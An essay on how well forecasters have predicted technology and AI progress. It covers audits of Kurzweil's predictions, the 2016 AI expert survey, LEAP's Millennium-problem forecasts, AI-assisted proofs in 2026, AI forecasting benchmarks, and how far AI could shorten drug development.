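Part of the gap exists because the audits covered different predictions. Luu's list includes the predictions for 2019, which also did badly in Armstrong's second audit. But the first four rows all cover the same predictions for 2009, and their scores still range from 30% to 94%.

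Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'. Kurzweil rated only 12 of his 147 predictions "essentially correct", his label for those that came true late, and Armstrong's volunteers also allowed two extra years. Ambiguity doesn't explain the gap either. If every "cannot decide" from the first group of volunteers had counted as true, their score would have risen only from 42% to 54%.

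Most of the difference must therefore come from how people read the words and what they believed about the world in 2009. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil calls a product "common" once anyone can buy it. For example, Kurzweil insisted that three-dimensional computer chips were already in common use. But IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey which forecast that these chips would not reach about 25% of the memory market, and about 6% of the rest of the chip market, until 2015.

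Kurzweil also predicted that computers would range in size from rings and pins to credit cards and thin books, and he marked this prediction essentially correct. Luu marked a shorter version of it wrong because people used book-sized computers but not the other kinds listed. Both agreed that small computers existed, but Luu required every item on the list to be true.

### Where does one prediction end and the next begin?

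The dispute over rings and pins is about how to count. Suppose a paragraph makes four independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being true. Over many such paragraphs, a grader who marks each claim separately will give the author about 80%. A grader who requires the whole paragraph to be true will give about 41% (0.8⁴), and one who accepts a paragraph if at least three of the four claims are true will give about 82%.

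This happened when Armstrong tested the method on ten randomly chosen passages. He judged five at least partly true, but a reader who marked the same ten accepted only one or two. The reader explained that Armstrong had accepted predictions that were mostly right, while the reader had required every part to be right. The reader added that scoring each sentence separately would have raised Kurzweil's score.

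Splitting a prediction into separate statements can make the score too generous or too harsh. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50% even though he was right only that local roads would stay the same. Splitting is too harsh when a single mistake counts several times.

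IEEE Spectrum makes a similar complaint about how Kurzweil marks his own predictions, saying that he tends to combine a plainly correct statement with others that are slightly off. For example, he correctly predicted that schools would use more technology, but in the same passage he predicted that students would work mainly by voice and stylus while software did the teaching.

### How much did the graders disagree?

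Armstrong's percentages are shares of ratings, not of predictions, and the two can differ widely when graders disagree. If half the volunteers call a statement true and half call it false, it adds to both totals even though the group has reached no verdict.

Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement in the 2020 audit. The average was closest to "true" for 3 of the 105 statements (3%), although 12% of the ratings were "true". It was closest to "false" for 32 statements (30%), although 52% of the ratings were "false". Neither method is wrong, but it is a mistake to quote the 12% as the share of predictions that came true.

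The volunteers disagreed most about the claim that computing would be everywhere, so that a student without a computer would rarely have a problem. People can check how many students own computers, but they have to decide for themselves what "everywhere" and "rarely" mean.

The choice of graders also matters. One volunteer in the 2013 audit marked all 172 statements and so supplied about a third of the first group's ratings, but Armstrong found that giving each of the nine people equal weight barely changed the result. All nine had volunteered on forums whose members hold strong opinions about technology, which could have biased their ratings. One reader proposed testing for this kind of bias by showing some graders the original predictions and others the opposite ones, such as "will not be common". If the shares accepted by the two groups add up to more than 100%, the graders are too lenient.

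The first group's 42% is probably the best single estimate for the 2009 predictions, because those volunteers covered all the statements in random order, followed written rules and had no reputation at stake. Given the Youtopia result and the undecided ratings, somewhere between a third and a half of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions came at least roughly true.

### Was that a good record?

A success rate of a third to a half could be impressive or poor, depending on how hard the predictions were, and none of these audits measured their difficulty. Under Armstrong's instructions, "computers will get faster" counts as a success. In the 2020 audit, the statement that volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist. Luu noticed that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be safe, such as that there would be no worldwide economic collapse.

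Armstrong argued that even 30% was far better than chance. Several readers asked what the chance rate was, and nobody had an answer. Most random statements about the future are absurd, so any informed person would easily do better than chance. A better comparison would be with what other people expected in 1999, but nobody asked them then to judge the same predictions.

Those expectations are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Admirers praise Kurzweil for correctly predicting in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and shopping, but the prediction was less original than it looks now. IEEE Spectrum points out that the French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for such a network, Minitel, since 1981, and nearly three million were in use by 1987.

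The rest of Luu's study shows why a success rate means little without a measure of difficulty. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others made predictions too vague to assess. The economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, had won all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan mostly bets against people who hold extreme views, so his record shows that he chooses bets well but gives little idea of what will change.

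Luu concluded that futurists who apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything do worse than people who know a field in detail. That may well be true, but the study is weak evidence for it because Luu took the futurists from an existing list and chose the more successful forecasters from memory, after some of their successes were known.

### A self-graded record with stricter rules

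People's grades of their own predictions are easier to trust when they set the grading rules in advance. The annual State of AI Report (2026), a review of AI research and business, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. Its authors word each one so they can check it within about 12 months, and they never edit the wording. In the next edition, they mark it as a hit, a partial or a miss and explain why.

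Through the 2026 edition, they had marked 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial got the direction right but missed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, 57% with half credit for partials and 67% with full credit.

The State of AI Report is much stricter than Kurzweil about dates, because it holds that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019 and did not change the score when chips became central to US export controls by 2022.

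They still grade themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partials, because the score can depend heavily on them. Of the ten predictions from 2025, the latest year, they marked two as hits, five as partials and three as misses. That gives a strict score of 20%, the lowest so far, but a half-credit score of 45%, slightly better than in 2018. If an outsider had called two of those partials misses, the half-credit score would have dropped to 35%.

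The authors also argue that 48% is better than it sounds because most of their predictions concern unlikely events. They may be right, but they don't publish a probability with each prediction, so readers can't check. 48% is an excellent record if well-informed people would have given these events a 30% chance on average, but an ordinary one if they would have said 50%.

Forecasters who score their own predictions can still report poor results. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave probabilities for what would happen in AI during 2017 and then scored himself. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22, only slightly better than he would have got by saying 50% every time. He did best on subjects he knew well and on trends he could extrapolate from data. He did worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a field was fashionable.

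### What did AI researchers expect in 2016?

The largest of these audits to use probabilities comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. For each task, one group of researchers gave the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

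Levermore (2023) scored the survey's median answers for when AI would achieve 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple computer programs and winning at poker. He checked which tasks AI had achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for a laboratory to do the work, so he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

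The current Brier score for these forecasts is 0.21. Levermore published a score of 0.19 on March 1, 2023, and changed it two days later after reconsidering his verdicts on two tasks. He explains the correction in a note to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, but an older copy of the article still shows 0.19.

Levermore then asked how the researchers would have done if all their dates had been earlier or later:

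| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The first row has two figures because Levermore's summary and main text give different numbers. With either figure, the original dates did best, so the researchers as a group were not clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic about these five and a half years.

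The gaps in the table are small, however, and a single verdict can change them. Changing the verdict on a task with a 10% forecast from "not achieved" to "achieved" raises the average Brier score for all 32 tasks by 0.025. One such task was to write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Levermore marked it as not achieved, although some readers thought ChatGPT had already done it. He calculated that the opposite verdict would give the "1.5 times as long" version a score of 0.28 and the "1.5 times sooner" version a score of 0.27, reversing their order.

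A score of 0.21 is also only slightly better than a simple baseline. A forecast that gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, to match the nine successes the researchers expected, would have scored 0.216. The researchers' unrounded score is 0.2125, so their skill score against this baseline is about 0.02. They were nearly right about how many tasks AI would master, but their forecasts did little to identify which ones.

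Levermore's method made the researchers' score only slightly worse. He rounded probabilities down, so if researchers gave a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten, he counted 10% for everything in between. Drawing a straight line between the dates gives almost the same score, about 0.22. The researchers did know something about the order in which AI would master the tasks, because shuffling their dates made the score worse. But they lost most of that advantage by being too confident about particular tasks. For example, they thought AI would probably master the video game Angry Birds within four years, but it had not done so by 2023. AI could turn a photograph into a video by 2023, although they had given that only a small chance.

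The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers who were asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years away, while other researchers who were asked for the chance that it would exist within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Levermore could score only the first type of question, because the earliest date in the second type was ten years after the survey.

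Some forecasts that looked good in 2023 now look much worse. The median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of proving and generating theorems fit for top journals by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. AI had not done this by 2023, so the low forecast helped the researchers' score. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't fully meet the survey's description, because AI did not come up with the theorem, but it makes a 50% chance by 2066 look far too cautious.

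## How well have forecasters timed AI's breakthroughs?

The researchers made their forecast about theorems ten years before the Riemann proof appeared, when none of them had seen a modern language model. Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 knew far more, but AI still solved famous mathematical problems sooner than most of them expected. Their record on other questions about AI is better.

### What LEAP's experts expected

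LEAP recorded experts' probabilities and reasons a year before the first of these results. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited widely cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy researchers for the panel. They answer a new survey every month and explain their forecasts in writing. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

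The second survey, open from August 18 to September 15, 2025, included the question about Millennium Prize Problems. It drew answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the problems by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

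The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave a probability of at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the most optimistic tenth gave at least 95%, and the most pessimistic tenth gave 10% or less.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. These panellists also cited the gold-medal scores that AI systems had just achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the fact that a computer can check a proof.

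Panellists with low forecasts mostly ignored Hassabis's remark or dismissed it as company promotion. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from producing anything serious on the Millennium problems. Others argued that a Millennium problem can take a whole career and may need new concepts, unlike an Olympiad problem, which takes an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques. They also noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years.

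The superforecaster Dan Mayland put the probability at 2% for 2027, because of Clay's two-year rule, but at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that his forecast depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis.

The year and a half Hassabis gave DeepMind to solve the Navier–Stokes problem ended in July 2026. An OpenAI system solved it that September. His prediction was wrong about DeepMind, but its date for an AI solution was off by about two months, far closer than the median forecast of any group on the panel.

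### Two Millennium problems in eleven weeks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can form a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a singularity can form, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth.

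OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its system found the proof. On September 1 the company heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it assigned groups of AI agents to all the open ones. About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

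Mathematicians welcomed the result but argued about the credit. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, said he was thrilled. He called two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, the heroes of the story. They had worked out how to build a singularity from an infinite series of layers, but the force in their construction was not smooth. The AI-assisted teams found a way to make it smooth.

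The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to solve a closely related problem. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work before its release. However, it said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute could make researchers wary of using AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

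In October, OpenAI released several hundred more mathematical results at once. On November 20, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and found every step valid.

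Alpöge's own timeline of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, covers 41 days. It begins with one of OpenAI's results from October 6 and ends on November 16, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, has a draft proof of more than 900 pages, but he says it is far from ready.

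### What the LEAP forecasts score

If the Clay Institute reports a solution by the end of 2027 and the five mathematicians agree that it needed AI, the answer to all three of LEAP's questions is yes. The median forecasts then earn these Brier scores:

2027: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81
2030: (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64
2040: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

The first two scores are much worse than the Brier score of 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. The third is better, although the median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would not solve the problems by 2040.

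The result looks different if "solved" means that Clay has accepted the solution under its prize rules. The answer for 2027 is then no. The table assumes that Clay accepts one of the two proofs by 2030:

| Reading of "solved" | Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay reports a solution | Median expert | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1.61 |
| Clay reports a solution | Mayland | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.36 |
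| Clay accepts it under its prize rules | Median expert | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Clay accepts it under its prize rules | Mayland | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Mayland beats the median expert on either reading because his forecasts for 2030 and 2040 were higher. But half of the median expert's total on the first reading comes from the 2027 question, where many panellists with low forecasts were predicting Clay's procedures as much as AI's abilities.

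The three scores are also not separate pieces of evidence against the panel, because a single surprise, AI solving a problem in 2026, was bound to make all three forecasts look too low. LEAP's 2040 question could be settled this early only if the answer was yes, so it is also subject to the bias from open questions.

### Forecasts made closer to the event

Forecasters had much more evidence by the summer of 2026. In May an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians gave AI models ten research-level problems, and the best model got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

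Even so, leading forecasters that summer gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem before the end of the year, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved. The Brier score is 0.90 for the 5% forecast and 0.81 for the 10% forecast.

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis alone were further off. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 only days before the proof. In July it had been in the 2040s.

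Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast by Claude, which gave a proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude's figure was low even for such a short window. If a proof is equally likely to come in any month, an even chance of one within nine years, roughly the Metaculus estimate, implies about 0.8% for any 40 days. At Claude's rate, an even chance would take about 150 years. The 0.8% and 0.05% forecasts get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.999, but clearly different logarithmic scores, 4.8 and 7.6. In a later review of its forecast, Claude described its biggest mistake as ignoring the question itself as a clue, since people were more likely to ask about a proof if one had just appeared.

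In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200, six weeks before the deadline. The bet was at even odds, so we can't tell from it whether Litt thought the chance was 40% or one in a million.

Mowshowitz found an even closer match in a story posted in July 2026, in which the Riemann hypothesis is solved on November 21, the day Lean's experts certified the real proof. In the same story, AI overturns Gödel's theorem the following February. With enough people writing about AI, one of their dates was likely to match, and readers forget the others.

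### What did the sceptics say?

After the proof, people circulated lists of sceptical remarks that looked wrong in hindsight. Most were quoted second-hand, and several were not forecasts.

The best-known example is from Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who reportedly suggested in mid-October 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and might be resolved around 2050. Häggström's link for this leads to another person's post on X, so Tao's exact words and any qualifications are uncertain. If he did say it, Alpöge's work was already about ten days old when he did.

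In a March podcast quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure it needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He may have been right, since Alpöge describes a proof that grew out of combining two quite different ideas. A mathematician could have judged the problem's difficulty correctly and still misjudged how soon AI would solve it.

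Häggström also mentions the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in September 2024 accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the problem. Marcus gave no date, but he objected to the ambition itself, which AI achieved 26 months later. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems. He was warning about what a proof would mean, so nobody can score his remark as a forecast of when one would come.

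The Clay president's remark is harder to excuse, because even a phrase as vague as "very far away" can't reasonably mean 15 months.

### Did forecasters underestimate AI before 2026?

Some of the same kinds of forecaster had already been too cautious about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. Four of them concerned what AI would achieve on tests:

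| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecasts were too low on all four, and the superforecasters' were lower still. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

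Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, members of neither group were more accurate than a rule that assumes no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than the trend rule.

A later survey shows how well people can do when there is a trend to follow. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals recruited through a newsletter and social media, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median answers with the results:

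| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics questions) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
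| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks in the table, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24% while the survey was under way. The respondents missed by more on public opinion, where their forecast was too high, and on revenue. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, even though half of them expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

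Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised three of these ratings, and the median respondent had given those increases probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time.

Forecasters in these surveys therefore did not always underestimate the pace of AI progress, and the researchers in the 2016 survey were roughly right in total about the first few years. The forecasters' largest errors about AI's abilities were on rare achievements, such as an Olympiad gold medal or the solution of a famous problem. They were more accurate about scores that were already rising.

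### How good are forecasts in general?

The largest study of forecasting platforms makes the failures on AI look unusual. Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues analysed about a million settled questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus for a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their main finding, that events happened about as often as the forecast probabilities implied.

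The average hides biases that differ by subject. According to Blizovsky (2026) in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*, forecasters gave probabilities that were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. For example, technological events that a platform's users gave a 40% chance happened less than 40% of the time. But correcting for this overestimation of technology in 2026 by lowering the odds of a Riemann proof would have made a poor forecast worse.

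Gilead told the newspaper *Globes* that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. Good calibration across a million questions is therefore mainly evidence about subjects where similar events recur, whereas a first proof of a famous conjecture has few precedents.

### Can AI predict its own progress?

AI systems have recently become about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Tim Harford reported in a newspaper column that superforecasters score 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8 on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

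Metaculus also matches a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up with superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. It objects that many ForecastBench questions, such as which footballer will score more goals, can be answered from databases and don't resemble the unfamiliar situations its clients ask about. It also objects that an AI can copy the market price. An earlier analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and market prices. The technical report *AIA Forecaster*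 (2025) supports part of this concern. Its system, one of the strongest, equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the consensus on busy prediction markets. Averaging its forecasts with the market's improved on the market alone, so its forecasts contained some information that the market's did not.

None of these tests covers the kind of prediction Amodei made. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A question about what will happen to cancer if powerful AI arrives is conditional. It also concerns events a decade away, and hardly anyone has a scored record of forecasting that far ahead.

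For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 into questions for six models. The strongest was GPT-5.4, which is now several releases old.

The models were good at choosing the method behind an advance. GPT-5.4 picked the right one of four options 79% of the time. But when predicting whether a claimed advance would happen by a certain date, all six models were right only about half the time, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. The models also tended to date advances too late. On advances published after its training data ended, GPT-5.4's median error was six and a half months.

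One forecasting question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a particular kind of drug could strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing their effects on breathing or the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that they would not, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear in time. When asked for a date, it predicted November 2029, but the finding appeared in December 2025.

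GPT-5.4's reasoning in that example was sound, because most claims that specific don't come true by a given month. But Wu and colleagues started from published advances and altered some of them to make false versions, so 43% of the claims in the test were true. A forecaster who relied on real-world base rates would say no far too often on this test.

The date questions have a similar bias because they include only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would appear to have predicted these advances too late, for the same reason that forecasts look too low when someone scores only the questions that settled early.

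GPT-5.4 also did no better than chance on the yes-or-no questions about advances from before its training data ended, even though it could in principle have read about them. The study is therefore good evidence that these models struggled with the questions, but weaker evidence that they underestimate the speed of science.

### Why did the Millennium problems fall early?

The explanation with the most support is that forecasters relied on base rates. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years before the LEAP survey. If solutions keep coming at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is:

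1 − e^(−t/25)

Mayland preferred a longer record. He pointed out that the problems had been open for about 100 years on average, so there had been one solution in roughly 700 years of effort, counting each problem separately. Applying both rates from September 2025 gives these figures:

| Forecast | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution every 25 years | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| One solution per 700 years of open problems, with six left | 2% | 4% | 12% |
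| Median LEAP expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 almost match the first row, as if AI would make no difference for five years. This may be partly a coincidence, since panellists with high forecasts mostly ignored base rates, and LEAP's question also requires that AI contributed. The figures in the second row are too low to use as a guide, because Clay chose problems that were still unsolved in 2000, which excluded any similar ones that had already been solved.

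In the summer of 2026, the base rate for the rest of the year was about 2%. The reported forecasts were higher, at 5% and 10%, so forecasters had allowed for AI's progress, but not enough. Astral Codex Ten describes this approach, starting from history and adjusting slightly, as the one that usually works best, but suggests that reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from building larger models, may work better for AI.

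Steady improvement in AI can produce a sudden result when solving a problem requires a certain level of ability. FrontierMath scores rose during 2025 in a trend that people could extrapolate. A famous problem has no such trend, because it remains unsolved until the day someone solves it, and an AI that can nearly solve it has the same record as one that is nowhere close. This would explain why respondents to Epoch AI's survey predicted test scores well while LEAP's panellists did badly at predicting progress on Millennium problems.

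Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that forecasters' repeated misses may need little explanation. Even well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes surprised, and progress in one area of AI tends to come with progress in others. The apparent series of failures could therefore be one underestimate counted many times, and forecasts may be more accurate from now on.

The two Millennium results were not independent. The same improvement in AI made both possible, Alpöge worked on fluid equations as well as the Riemann hypothesis, and his timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a result from OpenAI. The second solution therefore adds much less evidence against the forecasters than it would if the two were independent. If the median expert's 10% for 2027 was spread evenly over the period, it implied about a 5% chance of at least one solution by November 20, 2026, and, assuming independence, only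 about a one in 700 chance of two.

A single error can't explain the whole record, though. Those who answered LEAP's question in August and September 2025 knew that the 2022 forecasts had been too low, because AI had since won Olympiad gold medals, and many cited those medals. Their own forecasts were also too low, as were those made in summer 2026, after still more progress. If forecasters had fully corrected for the earlier surprises, their later forecasts should have been as likely to be too high as too low. Three rounds on one subject are too few to establish whether forecasters consistently underestimate AI progress, and longer lists of failed AI forecasts don't help much, because their compilers were looking for failures.

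Outdated forecasts are a smaller part of the explanation. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't return to revise their numbers, so active forecasters probably expected a Riemann proof somewhat before 2035. He doubts they expected one close to 2026. Outdated numbers also can't explain the summer forecasts or Claude's 0.05%, which were fresh.

Forecasters outside the companies also couldn't see the newest models. OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes on August 28, eleven days before it announced the result, so nobody forecasting in July could have tested it. Forecasters could have allowed for the chance that a much stronger model was coming, but they had little public evidence of how strong it would be.

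Traders have since become much more optimistic about P versus NP, another Millennium problem. Within a week of the Riemann proof, the price on one prediction market for a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Traders also gave a 16% chance of a solution before the end of 2026. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. He considers 16% too high and has no strong opinion on the new price for a solution before 2028.

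## How fast could AI bring cures for major diseases?

Testing a cancer drug takes much longer than checking a proof, which a computer can do within a day, because doctors have to give the drug to patients and see how long they live. Even if an AI found the right drug today, we would have to wait for that evidence. Predictions about cures therefore depend on how long human trials take and how many drugs pass them.

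### From an idea to an approved drug

Work on a new drug usually starts with a *target*, often a protein that researchers think plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target and test the promising ones in cells and animals. The best candidates then go through three phases of clinical trials. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the company may sell the drug. These are rough industry averages:

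| Stage | What it tests | Typical length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Whether a molecule acts on the target and looks safe enough to try in people | 4 to 5 years | 5% |
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in a few dozen people | 2 years | 50% |
| Phase 2 | Whether the drug seems to work, in up to a few hundred patients | 4 years | 34% |
| Phase 3 | Whether it beats a placebo or an existing treatment, in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3 years | 52%, including the review |
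| Regulator's review | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 1 year | Counted in Phase 3 |

Multiplying the last three percentages gives about 9%, so roughly one in eleven drugs that enter trials reaches the market. The odds are worse for some of the diseases Amodei named. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of a cancer drug's trials, and a less than 5% chance of getting through them. Estimates of the success rate for Alzheimer's drugs go as low as 0.4%.

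Clinical development has not been getting shorter. *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), by the health data company IQVIA, puts its median length at 10 years in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. Finding and enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Companies use those gaps to analyse results, make decisions and prepare the next trial, so AI could save some time there without any advance in biology.

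### How much time could AI save?

Suppose a drug takes 12 years in all, of which discovery and animal tests take 5. If AI made those 5 years instant, 7 years of trials and review would remain:

Speed-up = 12 ÷ (12 − 5) = 1.7

However intelligent an AI is, it can't do better than that by speeding up only the first stage. Halving the length of the first stage makes the whole process 1.3 times faster, and making that stage ten times faster makes the whole process 1.6 times faster. Using IQVIA's figure of 10 years for trials, the total is 15 years and the best possible speed-up falls to 1.5 times.

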